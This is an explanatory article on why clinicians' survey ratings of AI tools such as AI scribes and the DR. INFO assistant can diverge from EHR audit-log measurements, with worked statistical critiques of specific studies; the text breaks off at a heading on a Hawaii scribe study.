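# Clinicians' ratings of AI tools and measured effects on their work: why surveys of clinical AI can mislead

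## Survey ratings, workflow logs and clinical impact: what each one measures

Hospitals often ask clinicians whether an artificial intelligence (AI) tool helps them, but the answers do not always match the records of their work. At an academic medical centre in San Francisco, 86.5% of surveyed physicians said that an AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, had cut the time they spent on documentation. Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*, compared these answers with the same physicians' computer logs and found no association.

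Most of these tools work inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians read charts, write notes, place orders and answer messages. Besides scribes, they include programs that draft replies to patients or summarise long charts, and decision support, which suggests a diagnosis or treatment. A hospital deciding whether to keep such a tool can survey its users, count what they do in the EHR, or look at what happens to patients and staff. These sources of evidence often disagree. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital work and found that perceived workload, logged efficiency, safety and later outcomes did not consistently improve together.

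### Perceived usefulness and the Technology Acceptance Model

Perceived usefulness is the extent to which a user believes that a tool improves their work. The term comes from research on office computing in the 1980s, when managers wanted to know in advance whether employees would use a new system. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, proposed that this depends largely on whether employees believe the system is useful and easy to use. Davis wrote a six-item questionnaire for each belief. The usefulness items cover, for example, whether the system lets a person work faster and get more done.

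Davis tested the questionnaires on 152 users of four application programs. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they currently used a program, and at 0.85 with how much they predicted they would use one (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship). The correlations for perceived ease of use were lower, at 0.45 and 0.59, and the regressions suggested that ease of use affects usage mainly by making a program seem more useful. This work led to the Technology Acceptance Model, in which ease of use increases perceived usefulness and both lead people to adopt a system.

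The model predicts adoption from users' belief that a tool is useful, whether or not that belief is true. An accountant who wrongly thinks a spreadsheet halves the work will use it as readily as one who is right. Hospitals have good reason to care about adoption, because software cannot help if nobody uses it, but a high usefulness score does not show whether the software works.

Another difficulty with Davis's correlations is that the people who rated a program's usefulness also reported how much they used it. *Measuring System Usage* (Straub, Limayem and Karahanna-Evaristo, 1995) compared self-reported use with use recorded by the computer and found no strong relation between the two. Beliefs about usefulness and ease of use were associated with self-reported use, but their links to recorded use were distinctly weaker. Straub and colleagues admitted that this made it tempting to dismiss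 the research confirming the model as an artefact of questionnaires, though they also offered explanations that would preserve the model. Their result concerns how much people use a system, not how much time it saves them, but it is an early case of people's answers agreeing better with their other answers than with the computer's records.

Wang and Wang describe a survey of 1,377 administrative staff in 40 hospitals. The fit between an AI tool and the task was the strongest predictor of how useful staff found the tool, while trust predicted whether they intended to use it and whether they did.

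### The common survey instruments

Few hospital surveys use Davis's full questionnaire. Many rely on one or two Likert items, which are statements or questions with an ordered set of answers, usually five. The San Francisco survey asked, "How does the AI scribe tool impact the time you spend on documentation?" The options ran from "significantly increases time" through "no impact" to "significantly decreases time". These answers are ordered but don't specify an amount of time. One physician may use "somewhat" for a saving of two minutes an hour, another for ten, and a third may be thinking of the relief of no longer having to remember what the patient said. Reports of such surveys tend to add the two favourable answers, which is how 32.5% "significantly" and 54.0% "somewhat" became 86.5%.

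The Net Promoter Score (NPS) comes from marketing. Users rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend the product, and the score is the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 0 to 6. If 20 of 50 doctors give a 9 or 10, 15 give a 7 or 8 and 15 give 6 or less, the NPS is 40 minus 30, or +10. Very different sets of answers can produce the same score. The NPS is 0 in a clinic where every doctor answers 8, and also in one where half answer 10 and half answer 0.

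Task load is people's own rating of the mental demand, time pressure and effort involved in a task. The standard instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA researchers developed for people such as pilots. The full version has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the person thinks they performed. Studies of clinical AI often use only a few of these, so two "task load" scores may not measure the same things.

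Work exhaustion is a component of burnout. Many American studies measure it with the Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index, a questionnaire that asks clinicians how much they have recently felt, for example, emotionally exhausted at work. Unlike the other instruments, it doesn't mention the tool. Clinicians rate their own state, and researchers look for a change after the tool is introduced. This keeps enthusiasm about the product from influencing the answers, but the scores can also reflect anything else that happened over the same months, such as a holiday or a new manager.

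With any of these instruments, the number of people who answered matters as much as the score. One hospital in Wang and Wang's review had 322 registered users of an in-house language model. Of these, 91 completed its survey, and 44% of those respondents, about 40 people, reported saving at least 30 minutes a week. That is one in eight registered users. The 231 who did not complete the survey may have saved as much time or stopped using the model.

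### How an audit log becomes minutes

Certified EHRs in the United States must keep an audit log for security, so that a hospital can check who has viewed or changed a patient's record. Each row, or event, holds identifiers for the worker and the patient, an action and a time stamp. Researchers noticed that they could also use the log to see when people work and on what. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* includes six successive events from one health care worker in April 2020. The last column below adds the time since the previous event.

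| Action | Time | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Saved data in a flowsheet (a grid of measurements) | 2:14:25 | |
| Opened the list of past encounters | 2:15:00 | 35 s |
| Opened the list of other orders | 2:18:23 | 3 min 23 s |
| Opened the patient's history | 2:19:53 | 1 min 30 s |
| Copied flowsheet data forward | 2:21:32 | 1 min 39 s |
| Opened the medication list | 2:22:23 | 51 s |

The rows do not show whether the worker spent the three minutes after 2:15 reading the screen or talking to a colleague in the corridor. An analyst therefore has to choose an inactivity cut-off, a gap beyond which the worker counts as away. The cohort study *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* uses a common method, adding up the gaps between successive actions and leaving out any longer than five minutes. For the worker above, this gives 7 minutes 58 seconds of active time.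 A one-minute cut-off gives 1 minute 26 seconds for the same six rows, and a 30-second cut-off gives zero.

EHR vendors do this calculation for their customers and show the results on dashboards. The best known is Signal, from Epic, a large American vendor. Signal tracks every keystroke and mouse movement, which is finer detail than the rows in the table, and stops its clock after five seconds without any. Cerner, a rival vendor, counts time as active when actions are less than 45 seconds apart, or when a minute has more than 15 keystrokes, 3 clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, reviewed 102 studies and found that researchers who built their own measures had used inactivity cut-offs from 30 seconds to five minutes. Software must also assign each action to an activity. When a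 doctor opens a blood test while answering a patient's message, the time may count as "chart review" or "inbox", depending on the rule.

Active time then needs a denominator, because a doctor with one clinic day a week will log fewer minutes than one with five. Rule and colleagues counted 31 studies that divided by days, 12 by appointments and 9 by patients, and found 11 other denominators. Many recent studies divide by scheduled patient hours. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) did so for 200,081 American physicians on Epic and reported 5.8 hours of active EHR time for every 8 hours of scheduled care. Notes took 2.3 of those hours, or about 17 minutes per scheduled hour.

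Whether time in notes is measured per visit or per scheduled hour can decide whether a tool appears to work. Suppose a doctor spends 10 minutes on each note and sees two patients an hour. With a new tool, each note takes 8 minutes and the doctor sees five patients every two hours. Time in notes has fallen by a fifth per visit but is still 20 minutes per scheduled hour.

After-hours EHR time, also called pajama time or work outside work, is the most loosely defined measure. In Signal, clinic hours run from 30 minutes before the first appointment to 30 minutes after the last. Holmgren and colleagues counted all EHR time outside those hours as work outside work, including all time on days without appointments. Epic's separate "pajama time" measure covers 5:30 pm to 7 am on weekdays, plus weekend time outside appointments. A doctor whose last appointment ends at 4 pm and who finishes notes between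 4:45 and 5:30 has done 45 minutes of work outside work and no pajama time. Rule and colleagues found seven different windows among the studies that used fixed clock times.

The wish to please can bias survey answers but not logs. However, few researchers have checked logs against direct observation or another measure. Only 8 of the 102 studies reported validating their measures, and of the 58 that gave a duration of active use, 34 explained how they had defined it. Logs are therefore more reliable for comparing the same doctors before and after a change, under one definition, than for measuring the absolute number of minutes. Even that comparison is less reliable if a tool replaces typing with reading, because a five-second inactivity cut-off measures reading time poorly.

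### The results chain

For an AI tool to be useful, the model has to work, clinicians have to use it, their work has to change, and the change has to help patients or staff. Wang and Wang call this sequence a results chain and argue that evidence for one step cannot replace evidence for the next.

An invented example shows how an AI scribe can save time on notes without shortening doctors' workdays or improving patients' blood pressure control. A clinic has 40 doctors, who each see 16 patients a day, and buys a scribe that produced an acceptable draft for 95 of 100 test recordings. The doctors use it for half their visits, and the log shows two fewer minutes of note time for each of those, or 16 minutes per doctor per day. In the survey, 34 of the 40 agree that the scribe saves time. But they save it two minutes at a time between appointments, and they use some of it to talk a little longer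 with patients and the rest to look over test results that they used to skim. They go home at the same hour, and after-hours EHR time stays at 40 minutes a day. No prescriptions change, and the share of patients with well-controlled blood pressure stays at 62%.

The scribe in this example works, and the doctors are right about it. But a manager would be wrong to multiply 16 minutes by 40 doctors and report nearly eleven hours of new capacity a day, because patients can't book two-minute gaps. The longer conversations may well be worth the price of the software, but the clinic would need to measure them to know.

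Different survey questions address different links in this chain. Clinicians' willingness to recommend a tool is evidence of whether they accept it, and so of whether they are likely to use it. Answers about time saved are clinicians' estimates of a change in their work that the log can also measure. Work exhaustion is an outcome for staff, at the far end of the chain. No log records it, so a questionnaire is the direct way to measure it.

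Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and American hospitals report how often their staff complete a set bundle of steps for severe cases. Wang and Wang describe a trial, randomised by groups rather than by individual patients, in which AI extracted the data for this quality measure from patients' records and the hospital fed the results back to staff. Compliance rose from 70.1% to 82.9%, but the researchers detected no change in admissions to intensive care or in deaths within 30 days. This does not prove that there was no difference, because a trial large enough to show a 13-point rise in compliance can easily miss a small fall in mortality. Even so, a hospital that had looked only at compliance would have counted the project as a clinical success.

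The 17 studies that Wang and Wang selected measured adoption and acceptability far more often than costs or lasting use. Fourteen reported on adoption or readiness for it, and 13 on whether users found the tool acceptable. One reported implementation costs, and one gave a limited signal of whether use lasted. Wang and Wang chose the studies by judgement, so these counts may not represent the whole literature.

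## A pilot judged by ratings alone: the DR. INFO assistant in Portugal

DR. INFO is an AI assistant that answers medical questions doctors type on a phone or computer. It splits each question into parts, searches medical databases and journal articles, checks the sources and writes an answer with citations. It has no access to patients' records and cannot write prescriptions. Several public health units and private hospitals in Portugal use it, and in October 2025 staff of its maker, the Munich company Synduct, ran a two-week pilot there. Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026) reported in *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* that users rated the assistant highly for saving time and supporting decisions. The researchers collected only ratings and comments, so the pilot is a good example of evaluation by survey alone.

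### Design and results

Twenty-nine volunteers took part, 25 physicians and four medical students. They were everyone available at the participating institutions, and the researchers did not calculate how many people they would need. Each volunteer used DR. INFO on five working days of their own choosing. The pilot had no comparison group, and nobody measured how long the volunteers took to look things up before it began. All nine authors work for Synduct, and five of them are co-founders.

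A daily diary form had two questions, answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first was "To what extent do you agree that using DR. INFO today saved you time?" The second began the same way but was about whether "DR. INFO helped you improve your clinical decisions today", with examples ranging from information seeking to treatment. A final form, given after the pilot, had the Net Promoter Score (NPS) question, "how likely are you to recommend DR. INFO to a colleague?", and questions about what people had liked most and least.

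The average score for time saving was 4.27 out of 5 (95% confidence interval 3.97 to 4.57), and for decision support 4.16. The interval allows for chance in which 28 people filled in a diary, but not for any bias in the questions or in who volunteered. In 87.8% of the 90 diary entries, the volunteers agreed or strongly agreed that DR. INFO had saved time. The NPS was 81.2. Corga da Silva and colleagues mention industry averages of 30 to 50 for healthcare and technology, but warn against a direct comparison.

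### How 16 people produce a score of 81.2

Only 16 of the 29 volunteers completed the final form. Thirteen were promoters (9 or 10), three were passives (7 or 8) and none were detractors (6 or less). The score is the percentage of promoters (81.25%) minus the percentage of detractors (0%), which the article gives as 81.2.

The other 13 volunteers might have given any answer. Corga da Silva and colleagues recalculated the score under two assumptions about them.

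| Assumption about the 13 missing people | Promoters | Passives | Detractors | NPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 13 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 0 | 81.2 |
| All passives | 13 of 29 | 16 of 29 | 0 | 44.8 |
| All detractors | 13 of 29 | 3 of 29 | 13 of 29 | 0 |

If all 13 had been promoters, the score would have been 26 out of 29, or 89.7. The score could therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 90. The article calls the assumption in the middle row conservative, but it still excludes any rating of 6 or lower from the people who left the form blank. If four of them had been detractors and nine had been passives, the score would have been 31.

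Even setting aside the missing people, 16 answers give an imprecise score. Each respondent accounts for 6.25 points, so a single promoter who gave a 6 instead would lower the score by 12.5. Rocks (2016), in *Interval Estimation for the 'Net Promoter Score'*, compared several ways of calculating a margin of error for the NPS. The textbook method did badly in small samples. With 15 respondents, its 95% interval contained the true score only about 90% of the time. For this pilot, it also gives an upper limit slightly above 100, the highest possible score.

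One of the methods that did better adds an imaginary promoter, passive and detractor to the data before the calculation. The pilot then has 14 promoters, four passives and one detractor among 19 people, for an adjusted score of 13/19, or 0.684. The variance is the share of promoters plus the share of detractors, minus the square of the score: 0.789 − 0.468 = 0.321. Dividing by 19 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.13, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.255. The interval runs from about 43 to 94, compared with 62.5 to 100 in the article. A hospital's purchasing committee would see a product with an NPS of 43 very differently from one with an NPS of 94.

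### Who stopped answering

Twenty-nine people with five days each could have filled in 145 diary entries. The researchers received 90 that they could match to a person, with fewer each day. The table gives each day's time-saving scores and their standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers varied.

| Day | Entries | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 4.26 | 1.02 |
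| 2 | 20 | 4.10 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 17 | 4.06 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 14 | 4.36 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 12 | 4.33 | 0.65 |

Corga da Silva and colleagues report stable ratings over the five days, and the averages barely change, but the standard deviation roughly halves after day three. The answers were whole numbers and few enough to work out why. On each of the first three days, they varied too much for everyone to have given a 3, 4 or 5, so somebody must have disagreed that DR. INFO had saved time. Nobody did on day four, when the figures fit only nine 4s and five 5s, or on day five, when they fit only one 3, six 4s and five 5s.

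Of the pilot's 90 entries, 11 fell short of agreement. Ten of them came from the 64 entries of the first three days, and one from the 26 entries of the last two. Either the less satisfied volunteers came to like the tool more, or they stopped filling in the diary. Neither the daily averages nor the researchers' test of stability can show which happened. The test found no significant change over time, but it covered only the ten people who completed all five days.

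The researchers also looked for selective dropout by comparing the diary scores of 15 people who completed the final form with those of the 13 who did not. The average scores for time saving were 4.40 and 4.12, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.672). A gap at least this large would often arise by chance if the two groups did not really differ, but the result does not show that they were alike. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a conventional test can provide evidence against there being no difference, but never evidence for it.

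The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the gap that runs from the non-completers scoring about 0.4 higher to their scoring about 0.9 lower. On a scale where most people answer 4 or 5, 0.9 is a large difference. To argue that the groups were practically the same, the researchers would have needed an equivalence test, in which they choose in advance the largest gap they regard as negligible, perhaps half a point, and check whether the data rule out anything bigger. These data do not rule out a gap of more than half a point. The standard deviation of the non-completers' scores was also twice that of the completers' (0.99 against 0.50), so at least one non-completer must have averaged about 3 or lower.

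Similar diary scores would not show whether the missing participants would have recommended DR. INFO, because that is a separate question. In *German Version of the Telehealth Usability Questionnaire and Derived Short Questionnaires*, patients' willingness to recommend the service (NPS) had a correlation of only 0.105 with how useful they found it. Patients using telehealth may differ from doctors using a search assistant, but the weak correlation is a reason not to treat one rating as a substitute for another.

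An earlier version of the article stated that the analysis "confirmed that non-completers did not differ from completers". The published version withdraws this claim, describes the test as underpowered, and states that selective dropout may have occurred.

### The wording of the question and the top of the scale

The time question covers only whether DR. INFO saved time. Doctors who lost time to it can only disagree, as can those for whom it made no difference. The San Francisco scribe survey handled this better because it also let physicians answer that they lost time. Agree/disagree scales also invite acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement. The polling company YouGov lists acquiescence and leading wording among the main concerns in survey design.

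The decision question includes information seeking and retrieval among its examples, so a doctor who quickly found a drug dose could reasonably agree that the tool had helped, without having decided anything differently. Corga da Silva and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenEvidence, a similar assistant, in which doctors' satisfaction averaged 3.60 out of 4 although the tool mostly reinforced the plans they already had.

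Scores this close to the maximum also produce a ceiling effect, meaning that the scale cannot register further improvement. At least a quarter of the volunteers averaged a full 5 on each question. A volunteer who gives a 5 on a day when DR. INFO saves two minutes cannot give a higher score on a day when it saves twenty. If Synduct halved the tool's response time and repeated the pilot, the score could rise by at most 0.73, and probably by much less. A ceiling also makes ratings look stable from day to day. The article recommends a wider scale, which would help to distinguish enthusiastic users from merely content ones but would still not measure the time saved.

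The volunteers may also have wanted to be kind. They put their names on the forms, which the researchers matched by hand, excluding four anonymous entries. *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports that, in 450 interviews in Bangalore, people were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it. The Portuguese volunteers answered on electronic forms rather than face to face, which probably reduced the pressure to please. But several of the pilot's authors are doctors at Portuguese hospitals, so some volunteers may have been rating a colleague's product.

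Novelty can raise ratings too. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of tools, including search engines and AI chatbots, that were identical except for cosmetic details and a label reading "old" or "new". Up to 77% preferred the one labelled new, and ratings of the "new" search engine were up to 7.1% higher. An effect of that size would account for about 0.3 of DR. INFO's 4.27. That is too small to make a useless tool popular, but as large as many of the differences hospitals look for when they compare products. A pilot with five days of use cannot show whether the effect wears off.

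### Time saved against what?

A tool saves time only relative to some alternative. For a question about a drug interaction, that might be a reference service such as UpToDate, a web search, a call to the hospital pharmacist, or not looking up the answer at all. Nearly all the volunteers already used decision-support tools regularly, so the alternative was often a good one. The form left each volunteer to choose a comparison and estimate how long it would have taken. Corga da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings reflect perceived utility and that they did not compare DR. INFO with any alternative.

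An audit log could not have filled this gap, because DR. INFO runs on personal devices outside the EHR and the log would show only a pause while the doctor was using it. An observer would have had to time the doctors with a stopwatch, as researchers did at a hospital in Bangor, Wales, with Medwise.ai, a similar tool that finds answers in local guidelines.

Ejaz, Tsui and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of a Novel Machine Learning–Based Clinical Query Platform*, had an observer shadow ten doctors who used the hospital intranet and other usual sources, and later ten who had Medwise.ai. Searches took 88.1 seconds on average in the Medwise.ai group, compared with 41.4 seconds in the other group, and were no more likely to answer the doctor's question. Even so, the doctors who had Medwise.ai gave it a Net Promoter Score of +20, with four promoters and two detractors, and predicted in most of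 their comments that it would save time. One doctor praised getting "answers under one second".

The Bangor study was small, and it compared different doctors at different times of year. The doctors who had Medwise.ai were near the end of their rotation, so they already knew where to find things on the intranet, while the app was new to them. Medwise.ai was also an early product without a large language model. We can't infer from these results how fast DR. INFO is, but they show that doctors can recommend a tool and expect it to speed up their work even when timed searches with it are slower.

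On the final form, 8 of the 16 Portuguese volunteers who responded named slow responses as a fault, more than named anything else. Yet the 15 of them who had also kept a diary averaged 4.40 for time saving. Corga da Silva and colleagues reasonably explain that a question about what people liked least draws complaints even from satisfied users. A doctor who waits one minute for DR. INFO instead of reading a guideline for five saves four minutes and may still find the wait annoying. But if the doctor would otherwise have found the answer in UpToDate in 40 seconds, the doctor has lost 20 seconds. The article reports neither how long the answers took nor how long the alternatives would have taken, so a reader cannot tell which case was more common.

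### What the pilot established

Corga da Silva and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. Their title refers to "physician-perceived value", and their conclusions describe the findings as perceptions that can only generate hypotheses. They list the missing comparison group, the possible wish to please, novelty and the ceiling effect among the limitations, and call for larger controlled studies with objective measures. The first limitation they give is that nobody independently checked whether DR. INFO's answers were correct, and they state that physicians' satisfaction is not evidence of clinical correctness.

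The only evidence on accuracy comes from a separate benchmark test by Synduct's team. DR. INFO scored 0.68 on the 1,000 hardest conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench, against 0.40 to 0.46 for GPT-5, which had no medical library to search. In the results chain, the benchmark is evidence that the model works and the pilot is evidence that clinicians accept it. Neither study measured the steps in between, which are the changes in work and decisions that a hospital is paying for.

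Acceptability is still worth knowing. Twenty-eight of 29 volunteers filled in at least one diary entry, and most of those who stayed to the end would recommend the tool. If the ratings had been mostly 2s, Synduct could have saved the cost of a controlled trial. The complaints are probably the most useful result. Besides the slow responses, six of the 16 respondents found the answers too general or superficial, and four said that the system misunderstood their questions. Synduct reports that it has since worked on the speed and made the other two problems a priority. In *The ultimate question?*, Adams, Walpola and colleagues (2022) reviewed 12 studies of patients' experience and similarly found the free-text comments the most useful part of the NPS survey. They doubted that the score was sufficient by itself.

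The pilot also showed the researchers that a larger study should give each participant an identification number, and that nearly half of participants may never complete a final form. The larger study should check DR. INFO's treatment advice first, because the volunteers had used the tool for this in 47 of the 90 diary entries, more than for any other purpose, and a wrong answer could reach a patient.

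## Reported and logged time for the same doctors: AI scribes in San Francisco and Hawaii

Nobody timed the Portuguese volunteers, so Synduct could not check their ratings against measured time. Two American studies of AI scribes have both ratings and logs for the same doctors. In the San Francisco study, most physicians reported saving time, but their answers were not associated with their logs. In the Hawaii study, the number of clinicians reporting eight or more hours of after-hours work a week fell from 25 to 6, while logs showed that regular users saved less than four minutes a day after hours.

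### San Francisco: matching each answer to a log

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) began offering a commercial scribe, Ambience AutoScribe, to all its outpatient physicians in December 2024. With the patient's consent, a physician records the visit on a smartphone. Physicians chose whether to use the scribe and for which visits, and UCSF did not ask adopters to see more patients. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* covers the 310 physicians who started by early February 2025, 19% of the 1,658 eligible.

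Adler-Milstein and colleagues used EHR logs to measure each physician's time in notes, in active minutes per scheduled hour. They averaged it over the 12 weeks before the physician started using the scribe and over 12 weeks afterwards, with a four-week gap between the two periods for physicians to get used to the tool. The physicians received the survey about 90 days after starting, and 252 answered it. When asked how the scribe affected documentation time, 82 chose "significantly decreases", 136 "somewhat decreases", 24 "no impact", nine "somewhat increases" and one "significantly increases".

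Logged time also fell, from an average of 22.2 minutes per scheduled hour to 17.3, which was consistent with the direction of the change the physicians reported as a group. This comparison did not test whether a physician with a large logged fall was more likely to report a large saving.

### What an odds ratio of 0.975 means

The survey answers have an order but no units, so Adler-Milstein and colleagues used an ordered logit model, which works with odds. They first excluded the ten physicians who had reported spending more time, because these were too few to analyse as separate groups. That left 242 physicians and three possible answers.

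Three ordered answers can be split in two places. One split separates "significantly decreases" from the two answers below it. On that split the odds of the more favourable answer were 82 to 160, or 0.51. The other split separates "no impact" from the two answers above it, with odds of 218 to 24, or 9.1. The model estimates how these odds change with each extra minute of logged change:

log(odds of an answer above split *k*) = *a*ₖ + *b* × (change in time in notes) + specialty

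Each split has its own starting level *a*ₖ, but both share the same *b*. This is the parallel odds assumption, and Adler-Milstein and colleagues checked that their data did not violate it. The odds ratio, *e*ᵇ, is the factor by which the odds change for each additional minute.

The odds ratio was 0.975 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.01) for each additional minute per scheduled hour, so physicians whose time rose were slightly less likely to give a favourable answer. Physicians who saved five minutes per scheduled hour, about the average, had 14% higher odds of a more favourable answer than those who saved nothing (1/0.975⁵ = 1.14). The confidence interval for this five-minute saving is 0.95 to 1.36, which includes 1, so the data are compatible with no relationship (P = .144).

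The model predicted that a physician with no logged change had a 31.1% chance of reporting a significant decrease, compared with 42.5% for a physician whose logged time fell by 20 minutes per scheduled hour. That is an extreme case, because 20 minutes is almost all the time the average physician spent on notes. For a more ordinary fall of five minutes, the odds ratio gives a chance of about 34%, three points higher than with no change.

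### Could a real relationship have gone undetected?

The San Francisco result leaves some room for a real relationship between reported and logged time. For a 20-minute fall in logged time, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 3.4, so the chance of reporting a significant decrease, starting from 31%, could be as low as 27% or as high as 61%. Adler-Milstein and colleagues point to the slope in their predictions and suggest that perceived and actual time may match better when the saving is large. For a five-minute fall, however, even the upper end of the interval raises the chance only to 38%, so a survey answer would still be weak evidence of whether a physician had made a saving of ordinary size.

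The analysis left out the ten physicians who reported more time. This may have weakened the relationship between survey answers and logs if their logs also showed more time, or strengthened it if their logs showed less. The article does not report their logged change. Combining them with the 24 who answered "no impact" would have kept everyone in the analysis, with a bottom category of 34. Nine in ten of the remaining physicians gave one of the two favourable answers, so the result depends largely on the difference between "somewhat" and "significantly", which people use differently.

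The survey and the log also measured slightly different things. The survey question was about the scribe's effect, so physicians had to compare their current work with what it would be like without the scribe. The log compares two periods and covers every note, including those for the 41% of visits in which the average physician did not use the scribe. If a cardiologist's patients became sicker in the spring and needed longer notes, the scribe could save three minutes an hour while total time in notes stayed the same. The cardiologist could then correctly answer "somewhat decreases" even though the log showed no change.

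Random variation matters as well, because noise in either measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (none). *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the attenuation formula of the psychologist Charles Spearman:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

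Change scores can be especially noisy, since they contain the noise of both periods. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities before and after, and *r* is the correlation between the two periods, *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the reliability of the change as:

(*R*₁ + *R*₂ − 2*r*) / (2 − 2*r*)

Suppose each 12-week average has a reliability of 0.9, which is high, and the two averages correlate at 0.8 because slow documenters mostly remain slow. The reliability of the change between them is then only (1.8 − 1.6) / (2 − 1.6) = 0.5. If a single survey question has a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 between perceived and actual savings would appear as 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.27.

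These reliabilities are invented for illustration, since Adler-Milstein and colleagues did not publish any. Change scores can also be more reliable than this when people change by very different amounts. A study of 242 people would very probably have detected a correlation of 0.27. The P value in San Francisco corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.09. Correcting for the same reliabilities raises that to about 0.17, and the upper end of its confidence interval to about 0.4. Noise could therefore have obscured a weak or moderate relationship between what physicians reported and what they saved, but probably not a strong one.

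A Swedish study of another scribe, Tandem, gives some support to this reading. In Sanmark (2026), *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, 177 clinicians estimated that a typical note took them an average of 4.72 minutes with the scribe and 6.69 minutes without it. Sanmark compared each clinician's reported saving with the median time they spent editing drafts inside the scribe. Each extra minute of editing was associated with a reported saving about 0.36 minutes smaller, though this was just short of statistical significance (P = .06). Clinicians who found the scribe easy to use reported savings about four minutes larger than those who did not, but only about 15 people were in the latter group.

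The Swedish log is a weaker check than the San Francisco one because it has no figures from before the scribe was introduced, so it cannot show whether the scribe saved time. It also misses any editing that clinicians did later in the EHR. Ease of use and time saved, by contrast, were answers on the same form, as were the beliefs and self-reported use that Straub and colleagues examined in 1995.

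### How much of the logged fall came from the scribe?

Time in notes fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, a drop of 4.9 minutes, or 22%. The study had no concurrent control, so some of the drop may have had other causes, and multiplying it by a hospital's number of doctors could overstate the time a scribe would save. The "before" weeks were between September and early February and the "after" weeks between January and early June, so the two periods differed in holidays and winter illnesses. The volunteers also started well above the national average of about 17 minutes that Holmgren and colleagues found, and ended almost exactly on it. Some of them may have adopted the scribe during an unusually busy period that would have passed anyway (a form of regression to the mean).

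The review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* includes figures for 3,442 physicians. Time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among scribe users, and from 5.0 to 4.7 among nonusers in the same setting. Comparing the two groups reduces the estimated saving from 0.5 to 0.2 minutes per visit.

Adler-Milstein and colleagues had no such group, but they compared heavier and lighter use of the scribe during the 12 weeks after adoption. For each additional 10% of a week's visits in which a physician used the scribe, time in notes was half a minute lower per scheduled hour (P < .001). The comparison adjusted for the number of visits, new patients, interpreters, in-person visits, help from other clinicians with the note, and specialty. Physicians used the scribe for 58.7% of visits on average. If the relationship is linear down to zero use, that amounts to a reduction of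 2.9 minutes per scheduled hour, about three-fifths of the raw fall.

Even this estimate may be too high or too low, because physicians chose which visits to record. A physician who records simple visits and types up complicated ones will have shorter notes in weeks with heavy use, whether or not the scribe saves time. Recording mainly the complicated visits would hide a saving. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, used a control group across five health systems, including UCSF, and estimated a saving of 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours, or two minutes an hour.

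An effect of two or three minutes an hour would also help explain why the survey answers were not associated with logged time. A doctor who sees two or three patients an hour would save about a minute per visit, and few people can notice that reliably when visits vary so much in length. Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest the small saving as a possible reason for the lack of association.

### Which physicians gained most

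Physicians who had been slow documenters saved the most time. Adler-Milstein and colleagues scored each physician's baseline efficiency as the minutes per hour spent on notes above or below what their specialty, gender and workload would predict. The benefit of heavier scribe use depended on this score (P < .001).

The published coefficient, 0.0028, is hard to interpret on its own. The average saving was 0.5 minutes per scheduled hour for each 10% of visits with the scribe. For a physician who spent ten minutes an hour more than expected on notes, the coefficient raises that saving to 0.78 minutes. For one who spent ten minutes less than expected, it lowers the saving to 0.22. At the average level of use, the first physician would save about 4.6 minutes per scheduled hour and the second about 1.3. These figures are approximate because they combine the average saving from one model with the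 coefficient from another.

Heavier scribe use was also associated with slightly less after-hours work, about 0.3 minutes less per scheduled hour for each additional 10% of visits in which the scribe was used. Slow documenters did not save significantly more after-hours time than others, so their extra savings seem to have come mostly during the clinic day.

Adler-Milstein and colleagues conclude that "distinct groups of physicians are benefiting in different ways", with some feeling that they save time and others actually saving it. In a UCSF summary of the study, Adler-Milstein describes the perceived value of scribes as a help to physicians' wellbeing, separate from the time savings. This may be true, and lower mental effort is a plausible explanation, but the survey question in the analysis was about time, so the benefit to wellbeing is an inference. The researchers also did not identify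 two groups. If the answers are unrelated to the logged savings, physicians who saved a lot of time are about as likely as anyone else to report it, and many physicians will have had both benefits or neither.

A hospital that hopes to pay for the scribe with extra appointments needs to know which physicians have time to spare. Among 200 physicians whose logs show no change, the model predicts that about 62 would report a significant decrease. Among 200 whose logs show a fall of 20 minutes an hour, about 85 would. If the hospital gave those 147 physicians more patients, 42% of them would have no extra time, and the hospital would overlook 115 others who did.

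### Hawaii: reported hours and logged minutes

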